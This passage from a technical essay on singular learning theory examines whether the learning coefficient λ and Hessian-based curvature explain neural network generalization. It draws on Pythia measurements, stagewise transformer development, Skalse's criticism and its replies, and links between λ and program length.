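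Pythia's learning rate falls for most of training, so the experiments on Pythia cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of λ. Estimating λ during a long period at a constant learning rate would help separate them. If λ kept rising while the rounding error stayed the same, the correlation in Pythia would be due more to the training schedule than to λ.

### Stages of training

Estimated λ does not always rise during training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked it in two small transformers, networks whose attention heads pass information between positions in a sequence. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of estimated λ, split training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off, and looked for changes in the network during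 each stage.

| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and begins to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

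An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, the model became better at predicting the later tokens of "Dursley" when the name had appeared earlier. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which used different random seeds, and the last stage split further in three of them.

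The estimated λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were forming. The usual account of posterior switches, in which lower loss comes with higher λ, does not describe such a fall. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they regard these falls as an open theoretical problem.

Their other transformer, which had about 50,000 parameters, was given examples of a linear function and had to predict the function's value at a new input. Its estimated λ fell between training steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many normalization weights went to zero and made the output insensitive to other parameters. During this time, the network's predictions improved on inputs typical of the training distribution but became worse on unusually large ones outside it.

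Hoogland and colleagues compared λ with the Hessian only for this regression network. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue did not reveal three of the four stage boundaries. From about 20,000 to 40,000 steps, the estimated λ rose while the curvature fell, so the measures ranked those checkpoints in opposite orders. From about 120,000 steps, the curvature rose again.

The comparison shows that the estimated λ is not just another measure of sharpness. It does not show that the estimate measures anything beyond the Hessian, because the comparison omits the effective dimension, which equals twice the estimated λ on a quadratic loss at the same cutoff. The stage boundaries also come from λ, which favors λ in this test.

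### Comparing models at equal loss

In the Pythia runs, later checkpoints generally have a higher estimated λ but a lower loss, and they predict new text better. A lower λ can therefore indicate better generalization only between models with equal loss. *Patterning* (2026) includes the same condition when it describes λ as the quantity that determines which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours.

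Under the λ/n law, the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have an excess loss of only about 0.01 nats per token after 300 billion tokens, even if λ had its largest possible value of d/2. Training lowers the loss by far more than that, so a comparison between early and late checkpoints depends almost entirely on how well each one fits the data.

Equal training loss is also better evidence of equal performance on new data for language models than for image classifiers. Two classifiers can both fit their training images perfectly and differ widely on new ones. When a language model is trained on most of its text only once, its training loss is close to its loss on new text. Two such models with equal training loss will therefore have similar loss on ordinary text, which leaves little difference for λ to predict, but they can still differ on other tasks.

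Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used the Hessian trace to study this difference. They trained models to fill in missing tokens, mostly in artificial languages whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they could train several models almost to the lowest possible loss. To test what else the models had learned, they trained a linear classifier on each model's internal features to recover hidden properties of the text, such as a sentence's grammatical structure.

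In one comparison, two transformers with 235 million parameters both reached a loss of 3.20, but one was trained with an additional objective designed to make its features less useful for later tasks. The ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and a classification accuracy of 55.7 percent, compared with 19.3 and 50.2 percent for the other. The additional objective could have raised the trace and lowered the accuracy separately, without one causing the other.

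Less artificial comparisons showed the same pattern. When training continued after the loss had stopped improving, the trace fell and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points in one language and 4.0 in another. Among transformers of different sizes with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent.

These tests use a model's internal features. Networks that compute the same function can have different features, so a measure that depends on how a network implements its function can be useful here. However, rescaling an attention head's weights can raise the trace without changing the features, so the trace can predict accuracy only among solutions that training reaches.

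Liu and colleagues also prove that stochastic gradient descent lowers the trace once it reaches the minimum loss. Text is never fully predictable, so the gradients of individual examples remain noisy even at the minimum. This noise moves the weights back and forth across the valley of minima, which raises the average loss more where the walls are steep. Over many small steps, the weights drift along the valley floor towards flatter minima.

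The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on it. Under these conditions, λ equals half the rank at every minimum. Neither λ nor the rank can then explain why training tends toward one minimum rather than another, but the trace can. This kind of simplicity bias comes from the noise in training, and it can operate among solutions that have the same λ.

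### Measurements from 2026

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined how far the sampler moves the weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at all 154 released checkpoints. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the movement enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected almost only the localization term.

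They therefore measured the 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks separately, within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They replaced the training loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. Like the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, this divergence has its minimum at the checkpoint. They also used the same draws to calculate how much of each estimate the curvature alone would produce.

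To see whether the geometry reflected what each component does, they gave the model sequences of nested brackets and measured how its predictions changed when they removed a component's output. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the effect of removal had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in curvature, measured by the trace of the Fisher information matrix. Much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ than the trace is, was more specific to individual components, but it did not follow the growth of components already in the model's bracket-matching mechanism.

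Ji and colleagues attribute the part of a sampler's estimate that curvature doesn't explain to samples that leave the region where the model's predictions are preserved. Estimates for whole language models may therefore describe a much wider region than that one. Among related work, they cite applications of the estimator and similar methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores text for use in further training.

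Measuring curvature in large models also now takes less computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces critical sharpness, which requires fewer than ten evaluations of the network once the direction of a training update is known. By comparison, Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one high-end processor for a single estimate of λ for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

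## Whether these measures explain generalization or only correlate with it

The experiments on image classifiers and language models mostly found correlations, with many exceptions. A correlation can be enough for choosing between trained networks, but a measure that explains why networks generalize has to pass stricter tests:

- It keeps its value when we rewrite the same network in other parameters.
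- A derivation connects it to the loss on new data, and the assumptions hold for real networks.
- It predicts differences between networks with equal training loss. Otherwise it may only reflect how well each network fits.
- Changing it, and nothing else that matters, changes the loss on new data.

The requirement for a derivation and the requirement that changing the measure affect generalization come from different philosophical accounts of explanation. Marc Lange holds that mathematics alone explains some facts. A parent cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23, and no change in the laws of nature would make it possible. On James Woodward's account, X explains Y if an intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention does not affect Y by another route. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading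 predicts a storm without explaining it.

The λ/n law fits Lange's account because, given a data distribution, a model and a prior that meet Watanabe's conditions, a Bayesian predictor's expected excess loss must approach λ/n. The same holds for half the Hessian rank where it equals λ. Elsewhere, half the rank is only a lower bound on λ, so a low rank does not guarantee a low excess loss. Shoham and colleagues' derivation for the effective dimension requires calibrated predictions, and the PAC-Bayes bounds for sharpness apply to networks with noisy weights.

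On Woodward's account, ordinary sharpness is not a cause of generalization, because rescaling the layers changes sharpness without changing test error. The local λ of a finished network is not a cause either, because it can differ between minima that make the same predictions. But λ can be a cause when it is treated as a property of the learning problem. For a rank-1 target, splitting the single matrix into two layers lowered λ from 15 to 8 and also lowered the Bayesian excess loss, although the model could still compute the same functions. Sharpness-aware minimization changes too many things at once to show whether sharpness measures that correct for scale are causes.

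### Skalse's objection

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain generalization in neural networks. A large network can represent many functions that fit a small training set, and most of them predict badly. The learner does well only if it is biased toward the kind of function found in real problems. The λ/n law gives the rate at which a Bayesian learner converges, but does not explain why the learner's bias suits real problems.

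Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The only training example is x = 1 with the answer 1, so the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ because setting the other coefficients to zero frees the most parameters, and that the learner will therefore prefer the most complicated solution.

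The calculation does not support this. With squared error on that one example, all five functions lie on a single smooth surface of minima, where λ is ½ everywhere. If instead each function in turn is the true one and the inputs vary enough to identify it, the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. A coefficient that is a product of separate parameters adds ½ to λ whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity m differs. It is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function, which favours x⁴, but only by a power of log n.

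The example works if parameters are reused. If the coefficients, from x⁴ down to the constant term, are θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, then a coefficient θᵏ adds 1/(2k) to λ when its correct value is 0 and ½ when it is 1. This makes λ 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant function. This supports Skalse's conclusion that the theory allows a complicated function to have a low λ, as does Lau and colleagues' lookup-table model.

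Skalse also doubts that the posterior concentrates where valleys of minima cross. The losses x²y² and min(|x|, |y|) are both zero on the x and y axes, but the second has kinks and is not analytic. With x and y between −1 and 1, the low-loss area of x²y² slowly concentrates near the crossing as the loss tolerance shrinks. The share of that area with both coordinates within 0.1 of the origin is 18 percent at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 55 percent at 10⁻⁸. For min(|x|, |y|), the share stays at 10 percent, so the low-loss area does not concentrate there.

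### The replies

Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, thinks the theory is close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, even though Schwarz's criterion adds a penalty of ½ log n for each one. Issues such as the large-sample limit and the use of gradient descent remain open. He thinks the theory is still far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Skalse accepts this assessment as an exact statement of the criticism.

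Murfet adds that the theory makes the harder question more precise. For a single network drawn at random from the posterior,

expected loss on new data ≈ L(w₀) + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν is the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why networks have a small L(w₀), λ and ν on natural data. This is progress in stating the problem, but Murfet says that nobody yet knows what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes data natural.

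In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam disputes Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. Forré is right, because λ depends on that map as well as on the data distribution and the prior. The drop from 15 to 8 in the linear example came entirely from changing the map. But Watanabe's formulas take λ as given, and finding which architectures have a low λ for which data requires a separate calculation for each. Forré's reply therefore corrects Skalse's wording but doesn't answer his objection.

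A commenter gives a better answer by examining how ReLU networks differ from the polynomial. With one input, a ReLU network computes a line with kinks, and each hidden unit supplies one kink, defined by its position and change of slope. If the target has a kink there, the data determine both the position and the change of slope, and the unit adds 1 to λ. If the target is straight there, the change of slope must be zero but the position is free, so the unit adds only ½, as long as its kink stays within the range of the inputs and away from other kinks. Functions with fewer kinks therefore have a lower λ. As with low-rank targets in linear networks, the architecture links λ to a recognizable kind of simplicity. The argument still has to assume that real data come from such functions, but Skalse's own account needs a similar assumption.

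According to that account, a network with random weights computes a given function with probability roughly 2^(−K), and training resembles drawing random weights repeatedly until the network fits the data. Here K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Another commenter points out that a general argument supports only half of the first part of Skalse's alternative. If random weights give the function f with probability P, we can describe f by describing the architecture and then using about −log₂P bits to pick f out from the functions it can compute. Hence f's Kolmogorov complexity K is at most −log₂P plus a constant, and P is at most a constant times 2^(−K). Complicated functions must therefore be rare under any simple architecture, including polynomial models that generalize badly. But the bound also allows simple functions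 to be rare. A function with a 10-bit program could have probability 2^(−1000). So Skalse's alternative, like singular learning theory, doesn't explain why neural networks give high probability to the simple functions that occur in practice.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Both accounts assume that training picks functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weights that compute them. In 2021, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues tested this by estimating how often training reached particular functions and how probable those functions were under the Bayesian posterior. The two estimates were strongly correlated, although the researchers had to approximate the posterior. Skalse also argues that changing the architecture usually affects generalization much more than changing the optimizer. Still, changing one optimizer setting, the batch size, changed test accuracy by up to 5.3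 points in Keskar and colleagues' image classifiers.

The noise in gradient descent is another reason to expect some agreement, because it can make training resemble sampling from a posterior, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes. But this noise comes from differences between the examples' gradients. With squared error, these gradients are all zero once the network fits every example exactly, so the noise disappears and training no longer resembles sampling.

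The main argument on the other side is that gradient descent is local. For this reason, a commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* considers it a completely different learning algorithm from Bayesian conditioning. The two can favor different minima even with a single parameter. Suppose x ranges from −3 to 1, and the loss is (x + 1)² when x is negative and (2x − 1)⁴ otherwise. The minimum at −1 has λ = ½ and the one at ½ has λ = ¼. With 10,000 examples and a uniform prior, 84 percent of the posterior probability is in the region around ½. Gradient descent without noise goes to −1 from every negative starting point, which is 75 percent of random starts. Its result depends on how wide a range of starting points leads to each minimum, while the posterior depends on how much of the parameter space around each minimum has nearly minimal loss.

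The toy autoencoder behaved similarly when training moved it to the 5⁺-gon, which the posterior never favours. A commenter on Skalse's post cites modular addition, where networks that could learn the rule sometimes memorize instead. Skalse replies that memorizing solutions also have some posterior probability, so one would have to compare how often they occur in training and under the posterior. In Filan's 2024 interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet acknowledges that no rigorous theory justifies applying conclusions about Bayesian learning to training.

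The Bayesian formula may be inaccurate at realistic sample sizes. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives two reasons: the approximation errors can be very large in high dimensions, and the theorem requires an exact singularity. With λ = 5,000 and n = 50,000 examples, λ log n is about 54,000. If the neglected terms of two solutions differ by 0.1 per parameter in a network with a million parameters, the total difference is 100,000, enough to reverse a ranking by λ. Murfet considers the formula's accuracy an empirical question and points to its success at small n in the toy autoencoder. That network has only 18 parameters, too few for the neglected terms to grow much.

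### The Jacobian and discarded information

Suppose a network has one output and fits its n training examples exactly under squared error. Let J, the Jacobian, be the matrix with one row per example, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The Hessian is then

H = (2/n) JᵀJ.

When the fit is not exact, H also includes the error part that Singh and colleagues separated out. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues from this decomposition that the Hessian is interesting mainly because it contains J. At an exact fit, the nonzero eigenvalues of H are those of (2/n) JJᵀ. Each entry of JJᵀ, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the rows of J for two examples, so it measures how a weight change that alters one output alters the other.

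In linear regression, J is the matrix of inputs, so the Hessian H does not depend on the labels. H is the same whether the labels follow a rule or are assigned at random, so measures computed from it cannot distinguish a fitted model that will predict well from one that will not. In a deeper network, J changes during training, so H can carry some information about the labels. But predicting the output for a new input also requires that input's row of J and its overlap with the training rows, which the eigenvalues of H do not contain. This is a strong reason to treat curvature as a partial summary of J rather than an explanation of generalization.

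J also misses some higher-order effects. It is zero at the minimum of a loss such as w⁴, and it can be close to zero when an attention layer saturates, even if the network depends on that layer. The learning coefficient λ includes such effects.

One account uses J to explain where flat directions come from. Suppose m training inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Their outputs then respond identically to every later weight, so their rows of J can differ only in the entries for the q weights before that layer. The m rows therefore span at most q + 1 directions. If m is 1,000 and q is 200, these inputs add at most 201 to the rank of H. On this account, flatness arises because the network discards differences between inputs. A network that ignores irrelevant details should also do well on new inputs that differ from the training inputs only in those details.

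The account explains flatness more convincingly than it explains generalization. Training labels cannot guarantee that the discarded details are irrelevant. Nor does a low Hessian rank show that a network has discarded information, since spare units lower the rank without discarding any. The memorizing network for XOR was as flat as the correct one but failed on every new input. The account's original tests used networks with about 20 weights and four examples, and the number of flat directions did little to predict which solution training reached. Larger networks reached the extra-flat solutions less often, yet their predictions on new inputs varied less between runs.

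### Whether a small λ means a short program

Program length would give λ an independent meaning, because program length is defined without reference to any neural network. Its role in prediction comes from Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over all programs with a prior that favours short ones. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly invoke this method to explain deep learning, and points to a conflict between two computability requirements on such universal predictors. The method is attractive because it offers a guarantee for finite data. If a program of K bits predicts a sequence well, the learner's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about K log 2 nats.

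A similar inequality holds for Bayesian networks. Let A be the set of weights whose average loss on the sequence is within ε of some good solution's, and let P(A) be its prior probability. Keeping only A in the integral for the marginal likelihood gives

total excess loss ≤ nε + log(1/P(A)).

If P(A) is 2^(−20,000) and n is 50,000, the second term adds at most 0.28 nats per example. The inequality holds for finite n and does not require independent examples. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses a computationally bounded form of Solomonoff induction to derive an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that also covers data from a new distribution. The simple inequality covers such data only if the weights in A predict them well too, a requirement that can make P(A) far smaller. A commenter on *Proof idea SLT to AIT* warns that the textbook extension from programs to continuous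 weights relies on Laplace's method, and so fails for degenerate networks.

In these bounds, log₂(1/P(A)) corresponds to program length, and λ is only the rate at which that quantity grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. Suppose locating one solution's region takes 1,000 bits plus 5 more for each halving of ε, while locating another's takes no initial bits but 50 per halving. The second solution has ten times the λ, but its description is shorter until ε falls below about 1 in 5 million.

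For Turing machines, researchers have linked the two quantities more directly. A Turing machine follows a table with one row for each combination of symbol and internal state, and the row gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Replacing these entries with probabilities gives a continuous parameter space. With N symbols and M states, each row has N + M free numbers. A program that uses only N′ symbols and M′ states leaves the other rows free, so

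λ ≤ ½ N′M′(N + M).

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches this kind of relation between λ and program length. A setup with 4 symbols and 10 states has 560 parameters, half of which is 280. A program that uses all 4 symbols but only 3 states has a λ of at most 84. Short programs therefore have a low λ in this setting.

A program with a smaller learning coefficient λ is not necessarily shorter. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study how misreading parts of a machine's code affects its output. They show that the Hessian is invertible exactly when every part of the code influences the output independently, and that error correction removes lower-order terms from the loss, which gives smaller upper bounds on λ. For example, suppose the machine misreads an entry of its code with probability w on each reading. If one misreading spoils the output, the excess loss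 grows as w² and the entry adds ½ to λ. If the program reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, it takes two misreadings to spoil the output, so the excess loss grows as w⁴ and the entry adds ¼. Adding 20 unprotected entries to protect 100 such entries in this way lowers λ from 50 to at most 35, even though it makes the program longer.

Program length may also be the wrong standard for neural networks. A program can repeat a step a million times with one short loop, but a feedforward network has to build every repetition into its layers. Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, which are built from elementary logical operations, but calls this an unverified conjecture.
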